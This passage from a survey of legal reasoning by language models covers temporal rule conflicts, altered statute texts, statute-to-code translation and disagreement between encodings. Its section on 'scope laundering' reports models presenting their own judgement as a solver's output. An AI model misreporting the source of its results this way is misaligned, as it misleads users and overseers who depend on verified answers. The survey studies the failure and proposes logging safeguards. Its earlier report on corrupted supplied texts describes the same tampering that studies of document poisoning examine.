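The models could mostly answer questions about the law they failed to apply. When Huang and colleagues gave them a provision and asked which of two statutes it came from, the models answered correctly at least 88% of the time. They also got more than 80% of the questions about the transitional rules right, although there were only 16 of those.

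A short reminder to consider when events happened and whether a law applies retroactively raised GPT-5.4's score on old-law cases from 23.7% to 41.6%, and that of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro from about 14% to 47.4%. The reminder gave no rule for choosing which law to apply. Opus 4.6 reached only 11.3% with it.

However, the team tested the reminder only on old-law cases. A model that became more likely to cite old law, whichever law applied, would also have improved on those cases while getting worse on new-law cases. The better prompt for the spacecraft Act had this kind of side effect, so the reminder needs testing on both kinds of case before anyone relies on it.

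By autumn 2026 Huang and colleagues had added results for newer models, tested without the reminder. GPT-5.6 Sol did best on the old-law cases, scoring 41.0%, compared with 68.2% on the new-law cases. Claude Opus 5.5 scored between 28% and 32% on old law, depending on how much reasoning the team allowed it, and between 67% and 72% on new law. That is a big improvement on Opus 4.6, but the preference for newer law remains. More reasoning did not reliably reduce it. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 40.6% on old law at its low setting and 32.9% at its maximum.

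### What supplying the text changes

The models in TALD-Bench worked from memory and might do better if given the relevant laws. *Sycophants in the Courtroom* (Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,127 multiple-choice questions about pairs of EU acts in which, for example, one act repeals, corrects or extends the other. All seven models tested, which date from 2025 or earlier, did better when given the two acts. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a 2025 model, answered 70.5% correctly from memory and 97.5% with the acts provided.

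The team then altered the acts by changing dates, the scope of provisions or the relations between them, so that the text pointed towards a wrong answer without stating it. Gemini's accuracy fell to 14.0%, well below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. The other models scored between 13.4% and 31.8%. The prompt allowed the models to disregard documents that seemed misleading, but they rarely did so successfully.

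Molfetta and colleagues see this as excessive deference to authority, and argue that larger models are more prone to it. The evidence on size is weak. The smaller version of OpenAI's GPT-OSS scored 13.7%, and a version six times as large scored 13.4%. The larger of the two Qwen models did slightly better than the smaller one.

Deferring to the supplied text is also not clearly a fault here. A model has to prefer the text it receives to its memory, or it could never apply an amendment passed after its training. If someone changes a date in an act, the model may have no way to notice from the text alone. The finding is more worrying for whoever runs the search step, because a model will usually apply a corrupted text as readily as a sound one. A caveat is that another Gemini model wrote the questions and the alterations.

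Genuine texts are not always enough either. US bankruptcy law lets people protect some property from creditors, such as a car up to a certain value. They can choose between federal and state exemptions unless their state has opted out of the federal ones. The relevant state is the one where they lived for the 730 days before filing or, if they moved between states in that time, the one where they lived for most of the 180 days before that 730-day period.

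*OpenExempt* (Servantez, Lawsky and colleagues, 2026) generated 9,765 problems of this type and gave 13 models from 2025 or earlier the statutes and the facts. Some problems require only identifying the available exemptions, and others require finding the best way to divide them among a person's belongings. Most answers were graded with F1, a score from 0 to 1 that falls when a model includes wrong items or leaves out right ones.

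The best models scored above 0.9 on all five types of task in the basic problems, but no model scored above 0.63 on any type in the advanced ones. GPT-5's score for finding the best overall plan fell from 0.93 to 0.40.

To find the source of the difficulty, the team varied one feature at a time. With a single past residence, models trained to reason step by step applied the 730-day rule almost perfectly, and a second residence made little difference. Scores dropped most when a fourth residence was added, by at least 0.145 for each of these models. Adding belongings affected the strongest models much less. Going from two items to eight lowered GPT-5's score on the hardest task by only 0.034.

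The strongest models could ignore irrelevant facts on the simpler tasks, but such facts lowered their scores when they had to work out a complete plan. In one problem, a couple moves from Arizona to Wisconsin well over 730 days before filing, and one of them then spends 28 days back in Arizona on a boating course that has no bearing on which state's law applies.

Giving models the correct answers to earlier steps usually helped. But when the team told them which exemptions applied or how much each could protect, four of the six reasoning models got worse at calculating how much property would remain unprotected. Engineers who split a legal task into stages therefore can't assume that a correct result at one stage will improve the next.

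Servantez and colleagues derived the correct answers from their own encoding of the statutes, so the concern about researchers writing their own answer keys also applies to them. They reduced the risk by leaving out provisions with open terms such as "reasonably necessary" and rewriting others to remove ambiguity. The models therefore made their errors on rules that were about as definite as statutory rules can be.

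Results on other rules are similar. *DeonticBench* (April 2026) contains 6,232 problems on US federal tax, airline baggage, immigration and housing law. The leading models of the time did poorly on its hardest parts, and extra reasoning did not consistently help. In *DAR* (June 2026), Dou, Jurayj and colleagues let models look up provisions as needed while working on those parts. This improved some of the best results, but weaker models often did worse on problems that required calculation, while processing far more text.

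## Having a model translate the law into code

Encoding law by hand is slow. *Law And Order* (Han, Takashima and colleagues, 2026) notes that Direct File, the US tax authority's own filing system, took more than two years and $16 million to build. A language model can do some of this work. In the usual design, the model turns the legal text and the facts into a program, which a solver then runs. The solver strictly applies the order of precedence that the model wrote, even if the model got it wrong.

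### Three ways to divide the work

Jurayj, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2026), in *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning*, tested this design on US income tax. They used SARA, a public dataset built on nine sections of the federal tax code, which its makers had edited to remove ambiguity. It includes 100 invented cases that ask how much tax someone owes. Experts had already translated the sections and the cases into Prolog. The team compared three arrangements:

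- Direct answer: the model reads the statute and the facts and works out the tax itself.
- Full translation: the model reads the same text but writes a Prolog program containing the relevant rules and the facts, and a solver runs it.
- Facts only: the solver already has the experts' version of the statute. The model translates only the facts, with the five most similar cases and their expert translations as examples.

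An answer had to match the correct tax to the nearest dollar. If a program failed to run, or ran for more than ten seconds, the team counted the case as unanswered. These are the results for three OpenAI models from 2025:

| Model | Arrangement | Correct | Wrong | Unanswered | Estimated cost per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | direct answer | 48 | 52 | 0 | $533 |
| GPT-4.1 | full translation | 39 | 31 | 30 | $229 |
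| GPT-4.1 | facts only | 87 | 8 | 5 | $248 |
| o3 | direct answer | 56 | 44 | 0 | $6,432 |
| o3 | full translation | 75 | 15 | 10 | $47 |
| o3 | facts only | 81 | 13 | 6 | $60 |
| GPT-5 | direct answer | 76 | 24 | 0 | $299 |
| GPT-5 | full translation | 53 | 13 | 34 | $123 |
| GPT-5 | facts only | 86 | 9 | 5 | $16 |

Full translation reduced the number of wrong answers for all three models, but only o3 also got more cases right. GPT-5 avoided 11 wrong answers but lost 23 correct ones, mostly because its programs didn't run.

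All three models got the most cases right when they translated only the facts. Comparing this result with the other arrangements is unfair because experts had done the hardest part in advance. The correct answers in SARA also come from the experts' encoding, so the system received rules that were right by definition.

GPT-4.1, which does not reason at length before it answers, did slightly better at translating facts than the two models that do. The gap was much wider between two DeepSeek models. The ordinary model got 78 cases right, and the reasoning model got 40. Jurayj and colleagues suspect that reasoning models try to solve the problem when they only need to imitate the examples.

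### Putting a price on errors

The cost column estimates what a firm would lose per customer if it paid for its system's mistakes. If the system overstates the tax, the cost is the whole overpayment. If it understates the tax by more than $5,000 or 10% of the true amount, whichever is larger, the cost is 20% of the shortfall, which follows a US tax penalty. Smaller shortfalls cost nothing. An unanswered case costs $270, the average amount Americans spend on filing their taxes.

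Suppose a customer owes $30,000. An answer of $31,000 costs $1,000, an answer of $26,000 costs nothing, and an answer of $20,000 costs $2,000. A system that never answered would cost $270 per case, and several of the systems in the table cost more than that.

A few very large errors can dominate this measure. When o3 answered directly, it made 44 errors that cost an average of about $14,600 each. With full translation, it made 15 errors that cost an average of about $136 each. Most of the saving therefore came from the errors being smaller rather than fewer. The estimates are also imprecise, and the $299 for GPT-5 has a margin of error of $288.

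The formula is lenient in places because it omits interest on unpaid tax, and its price for an unanswered case excludes the 13 hours the average American also spends on filing.

Jurayj and colleagues then tried accepting an answer only if two separate runs agreed. When GPT-4.1 translated only the facts, this check cut wrong answers from eight to five and the cost from $248 to $40. For GPT-5, it cut wrong answers from nine to six but raised the cost from $16 to $29, because the additional unanswered cases cost more than the errors the check prevented. The paper's discussion attributes the $16 result to this check, but its table lists that figure under single runs.

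### When the model must also encode the rules

Few areas of law have an expert encoding ready to use. For the tax, baggage, immigration and housing problems in *DeonticBench*, models have to do without one. The model either answers directly or writes a Prolog program for both the rules and the facts, with or without worked examples. GPT-5.1, a model from late 2025, had these scores on the hardest problems:

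| Hardest problems | Direct answer | Prolog, no examples | Prolog, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax, amount owed | 16 | 44 | 33 |
| Baggage fees | 28 | 40 | 52 |
| Tax, yes or no | 54 | 20 | 29 |
| Immigration appeals | 72 | 66 | 61 |
| Housing law | 18 | 41 | 47 |

The first two rows give the percentage of correct amounts. The other rows give macro-F1, a score out of 100 that gives equal weight to performance on the "yes" cases and the "no" cases.

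Writing code improved GPT-5.1's results on calculations and housing law but worsened them on yes-or-no tax questions. The pattern differed for other models. o3 got 91% of the baggage fees right when it wrote code with examples, and 38% when it answered directly. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was better at tax amounts without code. Each row covers only 28 to 80 problems, so many of these differences could be chance. A score of 47 on housing law is about what guessing would achieve.

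To see what went wrong, the team compared the models' programs with reference programs on the problems that GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and o3 had failed on every attempt. In housing law, more than 93% of the errors came from applying the wrong rule. This was also the most common error in immigration cases, although programming bugs were almost as common when the models had examples. For tax amounts, the models most often encoded the facts wrongly, for instance by giving someone the wrong filing status.

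Between 75% and 100% of the errors on baggage fees were numerical. A solver did the arithmetic, but it evaluated formulas that the models had written with mistakes such as the wrong threshold or the wrong number of bags.

### Whether models had seen the test before

SARA has been public since 2020, so its cases may be in models' training data. *Reasoners or Translators?* (Kordjamshidi, Aslan and colleagues, 2026) tests for this with a multiple-choice quiz in which the model has to pick the original wording of a SARA case from among paraphrases. A model with no memory of the dataset should do no better than chance. After correcting for models' tendency to favour certain positions in a list, the paper estimates contamination at 25–29% for GPT-4o, 47–57% for GPT-5.1 and 91–92% for Gemini 3 Pro.

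These percentages do not show how much memory inflates a model's score, since a model can recognise a text without remembering the answer. Kordjamshidi and colleagues therefore changed the numbers in the cases, in the statute, or in both, and calculated the new answers with Prolog. On the yes-or-no questions that involve amounts, GPT-5's results were:

| Version | Direct answer | Facts only |
|---|---|---|
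| Original | 98% | 95% |
| Changed cases | 85% | 95% |
| Changed rules | 85% | 95% |
| Both changed | 73% | 95% |

The 25-point drop probably overstates how much familiarity with the test inflates scores. In the versions with changed cases, the false statements were only 1–5% off the correct amount, which may have made the questions harder even for a model with no memory of them. When GPT-5 had to calculate the tax itself, its score fell only from 80% to 74% with both the cases and the rules changed. GPT-5.1 fell from 82% to 66% on the same task, while GPT-4.1 improved from 42% to 49% when only the rules changed. Familiarity probably does inflate some scores, but the amount varies a lot between models and tasks.

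The facts-only arrangement was more stable, though not for every model. GPT-4o fell from 92% to 80% on the yes-or-no questions with both changes. The arrangement's stability also depended partly on the researchers updating the encoded statute to match the new text. After a real amendment, somebody would have to do the same before the system could answer correctly. The changes affected only numbers and dates, so the experiment did not test how either arrangement handles a new exception or a different order of precedence.

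Direct answers remained more accurate on questions that needed no calculation, such as whether one person is another's dependant. GPT-5 got 90% of these right when it answered directly and 81% when it translated the facts.

### Newer models and tax forms

More recent models write much better programs. In October 2026 Han and colleagues had models translate US tax forms and their instructions into Lean, a language for writing programs and proofs. The models wrote a separate function for each calculated line of a form. The team ran the programs on sample tax returns and had the models repair their code where the results were wrong. They then tested the finished programs on a separate set of returns that accountants had written.

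For the 2025 tax year, GPT-6 got 38% of returns completely right without writing code, and 66% when it could search the web. The program it wrote got 95% right at the first attempt and 100% after repairs. Claude Opus 5.5 got 40% right without code and 64% with web search. Its first program got 52.5% right, which rose to 95% after the model revised the whole program using the test results.

The paper describes a test set of 51 returns, but the 2025 percentages are consistent with 50 returns for the direct answers and 40 for the programs. The two methods may therefore not have been tested on exactly the same returns, although the gap between their results is too large for this to explain fully.

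Repairs can also make a program worse. On the 2024 forms, revising the whole program lowered GPT-6's score from 100% to 86% and Opus 5.5's from 92% to 76%.

Forms are easier to translate into code than statutes because the tax authority has already decided how the provisions fit together and written the result as a sequence of steps for ordinary taxpayers. The success on forms therefore shows that models can translate a settled procedure into code, but they may be worse at working out the procedure from the statute.

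### Code that does not run, and code that leaves something out

Models can fail to write valid code, especially in a rare programming language. In *Translating Tax Law to Code with LLMs*, Lorenzo, Pietromatera and Holzenberger (2025) had models translate French provisions on taxes and benefits into Catala, the language that ranks rules through exceptions. Without examples, GPT-4.1 wrote grammatically valid code for 2.2% of the provisions. This rose to 46% with one example and 89% with 16. The best of the smaller models the team trained on Catala code reached 93%.

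Heydari and Leowald cite the 89% as evidence that translating law into Catala is feasible, but the figure measures only grammar. Lorenzo and colleagues did not run the programs to check whether their results were right. In one example, the model had to encode a housing benefit amount that applied until the end of September 2023. The provision did not state an end date, and the model made one up, so the coded amount applied until the end of December. In another, the model dropped an exception that began "except in the case of" and added a date condition that wasn't in the text.

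When a model translates a statute into code, a missing condition is harder to notice than an error that crashes the program. In *LLM-Assisted Formalization Enables Deterministic Detection of Statutory Inconsistency*, Yadamsuren, Platt and Diaz (2025) had GPT-4o write Prolog for section 121, the US tax exemption for home sales. People who have to move before completing two years, for example because of a new job, can get part of the exemption. The statute bases that part on the shortest of three periods: how long they owned the home, how long they lived there, and how long ago they last used the exemption. GPT-4o's program used only the time they had lived there.

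A single person rents a house for a year, buys it, and has to sell it six months later. They have lived there for 18 months and owned it for six. The statute caps the tax-free profit at 6/24 of $250,000, or $62,500. The faulty program would allow 18/24, or $187,500, without giving an error message.

The program also wrongly reduced the exemption for people who had a reason to move but had already completed their two years, and it let one spouse's history count for both. With GPT-5's help, the researchers found these faults by comparing the program with another scholar's encoding of the same section.

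The same study asked GPT-4o to find an inconsistency in section 121, with and without the Prolog code. An expert had listed three provisions that a full answer should apply. The researchers used three prompts, once each. The answers to plain-language prompts alone covered 66%, 33% and 100% of these provisions, and the answers with Prolog covered 66% each time.

The averages are therefore the same, and the main reported difference is one provision in one answer. Yadamsuren and colleagues also gave the model the code as part of the prompt, rather than having a solver run it to produce the answer. The experiment is weak evidence that Prolog makes a model overlook provisions, but the faults in the program show that a model can omit provisions when it translates the law into code.

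A model can also add rules that are not in the source text. *Know Your Limits* (2026) had models translate clauses from confidentiality agreements into logic. One clause required each party to return materials on request. The model added permissions and duties that would survive the agreement, none of which the clause mentioned, and a solver would treat them like any other rule.

### Reporting a result that the solver never gave

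The same experiment found a failure that the paper calls "scope laundering", in which a model presents its own informal judgement as the result of a formal calculation. The models had to decide whether a statement followed from a contract clause, contradicted it, or did neither. Each model translated the clause and the statement into formulas and reported a result that was supposed to come from the solver. When the researchers ran the solver themselves, it returned "neither" in many cases where the model had reported that the statement followed from the clause or contradicted it.

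The rate ranged from 15.3% for the GPT model to 52.5% for Qwen, or 28.6% if Qwen's invalid inputs are excluded. The paper does not make entirely clear what the models were told to do. It describes the prompt in one place as an instruction to run the solver, and in another as a request to reason over the formulas directly. If a model received only the second request, it would be less at fault, but its answer would still not come from the solver.

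Checking accuracy would not expose this problem and could hide it. Claude's reported results had no proof behind them but matched the human answers 83% of the time, compared with 74.5% for the real solver, so choosing by score would favor Claude. The models tended to fill in assumptions that the contract left unstated, which often led to the expected answer. The solver could use only what was in the formulas, so it returned "neither" when a necessary assumption was missing.

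### Which failures software can catch

Scope laundering is easy to prevent. Ordinary software, not the model, should start the solver and take the answer directly from its output. The software should also log the program, the facts and the result, and the system should give no answer without a log entry. The model can still explain the result to the user but cannot replace it.

Software can also catch programs that crash, run for too long or return something other than an answer. Jurayj and colleagues treated these failures as refusals, which a firm could pass to a human adviser. Heydari and Leowald propose a design in which a checker also looks for subtler defects, such as a rule applied to the wrong type of object or a situation for which the program gives no result. The checker sends the error back to the model, which tries again.

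Only some missing provisions can be detected. The one-function-per-line design for tax forms makes a line with no code obvious. A statute has no equivalent units, and a section can have code that omits half of its conditions. Comparing two independent translations may reveal an omission in one, but not a mistake they share.

Generated code, like code written by hand, can pass its tests and still be wrong in situations they don't cover. The repair tests in *Law And Order* reached over 90% of the lines on the forms but only 44% of the branches, the alternative paths a calculation can take. The paper also compared 50 functions written by Opus 5.5 with reference code, proving 43 equivalent and finding errors in six. In one of the six, the model had left a colon out of a label, so the program never found the spouse's date of birth and never counted a spouse as 65 or older. A test using a couple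 in their forties would not have revealed the error.

The remaining mismatch was an error in the reference code, which gave some widowed taxpayers a benefit of $400,000 instead of the $200,000 specified in the instructions. Bae points out that tests of legal code usually rely on a reference such as a calculator, the administration's own program or another encoding. A model's program can therefore pass by reproducing an error in the reference.

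*Know Your Limits* suggests using the solver to direct a lawyer's attention. When the result is "neither", the solver would identify the smallest set of extra assumptions that would change it, and the lawyer would decide whether the contract supports them. The lawyer would not have to check every formula, but this method would never show them a false rule that already produces a definite answer.

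## When the code fixes a wrong or disputed reading

The Australian government once used an automated system, known as "robodebt", to find supposed welfare overpayments. *Encoding legislation* (Witt, Huggins and colleagues, 2023) describes how legal errors in the system's code led the government to claim hundreds of thousands of debts that people did not owe. A class action ended in a settlement worth more than A$1.8 billion. Executing the code more reliably would not have prevented the false claims, because the rules in it were wrong.

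A misreading of the law is easy to overlook because it doesn't crash the program. Sometimes nobody can say for certain that the reading is wrong, because lawyers disagree about the provision and whoever wrote the code has taken a side, perhaps without noticing.

### Comparing encodings case by case

One way to find such choices is to have several encoders translate the same provision and look for cases that their programs decide differently. Vernie and Grabmair (2026), in *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them*, did this with nine language models and ten provisions of EU law, including some on data protection, unfair contract terms and prohibited uses of AI.

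They illustrate the method with an invented rule. An organisation may keep personal data if it has a legal basis and no ground for deletion applies. The rule lists two grounds, that the retention period has expired and that the person has requested erasure, but has no "and" or "or" between them. Two encoders could reasonably write:

- Encoding A: keep the data if there is a legal basis and not (expired or requested).
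- Encoding B: keep the data if there is a legal basis and not (expired and requested).

The comparison has five steps:

1. Each model writes its encoding as a tree. At the top is a yes-or-no question, such as whether the organisation may keep the data. The branches combine conditions with "and", "or" and their negations.
2. Claude Opus 4.6 matches the conditions that mean the same thing in different trees, since two encoders rarely use the same words.
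3. For each pair of trees, software takes the most detailed conditions that both contain and treats them as inputs. If encoding B also lists the ways to request erasure, the comparison ignores them, because A has nothing to match them with.
4. A solver finds all the combinations of inputs on which the two encodings disagree, and drops any facts that make no difference. In the example, A and B disagree whenever there is a legal basis and exactly one of the two grounds is present.
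5. Claude Opus 4.6 turns selected disagreements into short scenarios for a lawyer to judge. For instance, a hospital's retention period for a patient's records ended last month, and the patient has not requested erasure. Under A the hospital must delete the records, and under B it may keep them.

The nine models produced 90 encodings, which make 360 pairs. Vernie and Grabmair excluded pairs that had too little in common for a useful comparison, which left 304. About half of these disagreed on at least one combination of facts. Even among the pairs whose structure overlapped most, 58% disagreed on at least one combination. A reviewer who sees the same conditions in two encodings therefore can't assume that they decide cases the same way.

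The 50% figure does not measure how many real cases would come out differently. A pair counts as disagreeing even if the two differ only on a far-fetched combination of facts, because the solver does not account for how likely each combination is. Some pairs had a single pattern of disagreement and one had 58,283. Gemini 3.1 Pro's encodings disagreed with the others in 71% of pairs and Qwen 3.5's in 32%, but these rates don't rank the models by accuracy, because a model can disagree with the others and be right.

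### One exception, attached in two ways

Article 5(1)(g) of the EU's AI Act prohibits systems that categorise individuals by biometric data, such as facial features, to infer their race, political opinions or certain other traits. The prohibition does not cover "labelling or filtering of lawfully acquired biometric datasets" or "categorizing of biometric data in the area of law enforcement". The wording leaves it unclear whether the police must also use lawfully acquired data.

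In one scenario, a company called SecureBio sells police forces a system that infers people's race from the geometry of their faces. The system does not label or filter lawfully acquired datasets. The encodings by Claude Opus 4.6, Kimi K2.5, MiniMax M2.7 and Mistral Large 3 classify it as prohibited, while those by Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4, GLM-5.1 and Qwen 3.5 classify it as allowed. The ninth encoding, by DeepSeek-V3.2, has no branch where this disagreement could arise.

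Vernie and Grabmair trace the split to a single logical operator. Gemini's encoding allows the exception if either part is true. Police use makes the second part true, so the exception applies to SecureBio. Claude's encoding allows the exception only if both parts are true. The first part is false here, so the prohibition stands.

The models had to work from the article alone, although other documents help to interpret it. The Act's recital 30, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, exempts the lawful labelling, filtering or categorisation of lawfully acquired datasets, and mentions law enforcement only as an example. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* summarises the European Commission's guidelines as exempting the labelling or filtering of such datasets, including for law enforcement. The law firm Freshfields adds that the exception extends beyond the police,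 for example to sorting medical images by skin colour to improve diagnosis.

These documents suggest that SecureBio's system is prohibited, but they also expose a problem with Claude's encoding. If the two parts of the exception are the only conditions under its operator, the possible readings compare as follows for systems that infer race:

| Use | Either part is enough (Gemini) | Both parts required (Claude) | Recital 30 |
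|---|---|---|---|
| Police sort a lawfully acquired set of photographs | allowed | allowed | allowed |
| Police categorise people from unlawfully acquired images | allowed | prohibited | prohibited |
| A hospital labels a lawfully acquired set of images | allowed | prohibited | allowed |

Claude's encoding gives the answer that is more likely correct for SecureBio but would wrongly stop the hospital. A lawyer who reviewed only the SecureBio scenario might approve the encoding.

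The interpretation is still disputed despite the recital. Vernie and Grabmair cite civil-society analyses that favour a narrower reading than the Commission's, while Biometric Update's *All eyes on AI Act exemptions* reported that the police had received an exemption for such systems. According to the European Commission's *Commission publishes guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices*, the guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation. A rule engine would still give SecureBio a firm answer, but that answer would depend on which model had written the code.

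### Mistakes that every encoding shares

If all nine models overlook the same exception, every pair agrees on the cases it covers and the solver reports nothing.

Another scenario comes close to this. Under the EU directive on unfair contract terms, a term that the consumer did not individually negotiate is unfair if, contrary to good faith, it puts the consumer at a significant disadvantage. A term always counts as not negotiated if the business drafted it in advance and the consumer therefore could not influence it. A business that claims to have negotiated a standard term must prove it.

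In the scenario, a gym manager signing up a new member, Maria, improvises a clause that limits the gym's liability for injuries to €500. Maria has no chance to change it, and the manager has no evidence of any negotiation. Kimi's encoding treats a term as not negotiated only if the business both drafted it in advance and fails to prove negotiation. Since the manager made up the clause on the spot, Kimi's encoding classifies it as fair. Claude's and GLM's encodings require only one of the two conditions, so they classify it as unfair.

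Vernie and Grabmair consider Kimi's encoding a plain mistake, because the rule on proof is meant to protect consumers, not to add a hurdle for them. They also find that both Kimi's and GLM's encodings wrongly treat drafting in advance as part of the definition of a non-negotiated term. The directive gives it only as one case in which a term certainly counts as non-negotiated. GLM's encoding still reaches the right result for Maria through the rule on proof, and comparing the two encodings does not reveal their shared error.

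The method has other weak points. A language model decides which conditions match, and Vernie and Grabmair could test whether its decisions were consistent but not whether they were correct. They also did not check systematically whether the scenarios accurately reflect the solver's output. The method is best suited to finding questions for a lawyer. Agreement among the encodings, even all nine, is weak evidence that they are right.

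### Trained lawyers diverge too

Human encoders also make different choices. In late 2020, Witt and colleagues had three legally trained research assistants encode parts of the Australian Copyright Act. All three already worked on the same project and used the same programming language, which lets an encoder state that one rule outranks another.

In the first week, they worked separately on exceptions to copyright, such as the one for research or study. In the second week, they began with a two-hour meeting to agree on key terms, and then separately encoded other sections, including those on what copyright covers and what infringes it. The researchers measured how many terms and rules each pair of coders had in common, before and after tidying up differences such as spelling and tense:

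| Average overlap between two coders | Week 1 | Week 2, with agreed terms |
|---|---|---|
| Terms, as submitted | 4% | 58% |
| Terms, after tidying | 40% | 85% |
| Rules, as submitted | 0% | 1% |
| Rules, after tidying | 17% | 39% |

Agreeing on terms probably helped, but we can't tell how much because we had three people and different sections each week. It helped much less with the rules, most of which still did not match.

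These figures overstate the legal disagreement because they measure differences in the text of the code, not in its results. Two programs can be written differently and still decide every case the same way. For example, one coder used a single term for "research or study" where another used eight narrower ones. That choice could still affect the results, because an Australian court has considered "research" and "study" separately.

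Some differences in coding style can also change results. Copyright owners have an exclusive right to rent out certain works in sound recordings, but not computer programs. One coder made "not a computer program" a condition of the right. Another wrote a general rule granting the right, an exception for computer programs, and a statement that the exception outranks the rule. Witt's team call both versions technically sound. But in this coding language, a rule applies only once all its conditions are established. If nobody has recorded whether the work is a computer program, only the second version grants the right.

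The coders differed more clearly on a legal point when they encoded the factors for deciding whether copying for research is fair. The Act lists five matters to which regard "shall be had". Two coders made it an obligation to consider them, and the third did not. Only one of the three published rules includes how substantial the copied part was, though the other coders may have dealt with that elsewhere.

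*Toward Robust Legal Text Formalization into Defeasible Deontic Logic using LLMs* (2025) notes that only courts can give an authoritative interpretation, and only of provisions at issue in a dispute before them. Australian federal courts cannot advise in advance, so an encoder can't ask them which encoding is correct. Witt and colleagues recommend checking each encoding against the whole Act, its purpose and existing case law, which narrows the choices but leaves some open.

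### Testing a reading against outside records

Where no court has ruled, encoders can still check their code against outcomes recorded by people who did not write it. Bae's study of Korean companies compares code with the status that the companies disclosed in their annual reports. It tests a disputed reading as well as an overlooked rule.

Small and medium-sized companies in Korea get advantages in taxation, finance and public procurement. In 2015 the country replaced its size limits based on employees and capital with ceilings on average revenue. A transitional provision let companies that had qualified under the old rules keep their status until 31 March 2018. A company above the new ceiling could therefore still count as small or medium-sized in March 2017.

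An encoder could easily miss the transitional provisions in Korean amending laws because they are in addenda, which are as binding as the rest of the law but never become part of its numbered articles. The official consolidated text includes the addenda at the end, even those that have expired.

When Bae encoded this provision, agreement rose from 83–86% to 89–90% for the financial years 2015 to 2017, when the provision mattered most, but only from 87.8% to 88.9% over all 10,901 company-years. An overall score can therefore hide a missing rule that decides the outcome for a particular group.

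The same provision contains a sentence with two possible meanings. At the time, Korean law normally let companies that outgrew the limits keep small-company status for three more years. The sentence excludes companies protected by the transitional provision from this grace period. This may mean only that the two protections cannot overlap, so the three years start when the transitional protection ends, or it may mean that these companies never get the grace period. A company that was still too large on 1 April 2018 keeps its status for three more years under the first reading and loses it immediately under the second.

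Bae encoded the second reading. The two readings give different answers for 189 company-years, and the disclosures match Bae's reading in 130 of them and the other in 59. The 189 company-years come from only 78 companies. Disclosures from 51 of these companies mostly fit Bae's reading, those from 26 mostly fit the other, and those from one are evenly split.

This evidence depends heavily on data quality. The count was almost even, at 113 to 104, before Bae corrected errors in how software had extracted companies' status from their reports. Bae then checked all 189 reports by hand. Nineteen said only "not applicable", and without them the count is 111 to 59.

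The reports that fit the other reading are also weaker evidence than a simple count implies. Nine companies consistently claimed small-company status in the years when the readings differed. Eight of them repeated, word for word, the sentence they had used while the transitional protection still applied, so they may not have considered the question. A company that gives up its status loses benefits, so it is more likely to have looked at the rules.

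Bae found no court decision or official interpretation that settles which reading is correct. A practising lawyer who reviewed the code preferred the second reading but recommended presenting both. The disclosures show how companies applied the provision, which is useful evidence about a disputed reading, but the companies could all have misread the law. Choosing the other reading would have lowered the overall score only from 89.1% to 88.5%, so a developer who looked only at that number would have had little reason to investigate.

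### How an author's own answers inflate the score

Suppose an encoder's program is wrong about 11 of 100 companies, and the encoder grades other programs by how often they match its answers. A program that matches every answer, including the mistakes, scores 100 but is right about only 89 companies. A program that avoids five of the mistakes and makes no new ones is right about 94 companies but scores 95, so it ranks below the less accurate program.

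In Bae's study, when Gemini 3.8 Flash received the relevant provisions, including the addenda, the programs it wrote agreed with Bae's own code in 98.9% of cases and with the companies' disclosures in 89.0%. The first figure shows that the model could reproduce Bae's interpretation, but it is much weaker evidence that the interpretation was right.

The choice of answer key also affects which improvements look worthwhile. Giving Gemini the fuller set of provisions instead of a short fixed list raised its score against Bae's code by 2.1 percentage points, but raised its score against the disclosures by only 0.6 points. Bae notes that some of this difference is automatic, since a program that copies the author more faithfully also copies the author's mistakes.

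Automatic repair can have the same problem. Bae wrote a test based on the second reading of the transitional provision and had a model correct any program that failed it. As expected, one repaired program agreed more closely with Bae's code. Where the repair had changed its decisions, the disclosures supported the new answer 215 times and the old one 170 times. With the uncorrected data, however, they had supported the old answer 212 times and the new one 192 times. The test had made the program conform to Bae's reading, but whether this was an improvement depended on the quality of the outside records.

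Independent answer keys contain errors too. Bae also compared code for US income tax with TAXSIM, a calculator that other researchers maintain. For one 66-year-old taxpayer in 2023, the tax due under the law was $173,949.50, but TAXSIM calculated $176,593.00 because it was still using the 2022 tax brackets. An encoder who trusted TAXSIM would have changed correct code to match its error.

The Korean key was not fully independent of the final code either. Bae had two options for when the ordinary grace period starts and chose the one that fitted the disclosures better, which raised overall agreement from 87.3% to 89.1%. To check this choice, Bae made it again using half of the companies and tested it on the other half, where it also did better. The choice therefore probably does not fit only particular companies, but a mistake shared by most companies would appear in both halves.

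Agreement was 89%, but Bae did not necessarily misread the law in the other 11% of cases. The code leaves out the rules that deny small-company status to firms with certain owners or affiliates. In a sample of 60 disagreements, about a third appeared to involve these rules, and roughly another quarter grace periods that companies may have used before the data began. A developer therefore has to examine individual disagreements to find out whether the code, the facts or the record is wrong.

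### When the maxims point in opposite directions

The order of precedence itself can also be disputed, for example when the maxim that higher law prevails conflicts with the maxim that later law prevails.

Dovier, Dreossi and colleagues (2026), in *XAI-LAW*, encountered a disputed reading while encoding parts of the Italian Criminal Code together with court rulings. In 2008 Italy's highest criminal court, the Court of Cassation, classified neck pain as an illness. In 2022 a lower court in Bari ruled that it was only pain. The classification matters because an attack that causes only pain, and no illness, cannot count as the crime of personal injury.

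If the program puts the later ruling first, an attack that caused neck pain does not count as personal injury, but if it puts the higher court first, the attack can qualify. An encoder would settle this point of criminal law just by listing the maxims in some order, and the program would apply that choice to every defendant.

Dovier and colleagues chose not to rank the two rulings. Their program, XAI-LAW, derives both "illness" and "only pain" and adds a third conclusion, "contradiction", which alerts the user to the conflict. It shows the judge both results, whereas Catala would stop with an error if two unranked rules both gave a value.

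The program also flags conflicts between a ruling and the encoded articles. Under those articles, violence against the victim turns a snatch theft into robbery. In one case, the program classified the facts as robbery, but the court had convicted the offender of snatch theft. The program reports the contradiction and does not force the ruling to fit the articles.

Italian courts may use earlier rulings as guidance, but those rulings do not become part of the criminal code. The system therefore marks any outcome that relies on a rule learned from past judgments, so a judge can see that it did not come from the code's articles alone.

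The warning about neck pain works because the encoders knew of both rulings and wrote a rule that names the two conflicting conclusions. If they had found only the Bari judgment, the program would have reported "only pain" without a warning.

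## Making the model take the rules in a fixed order

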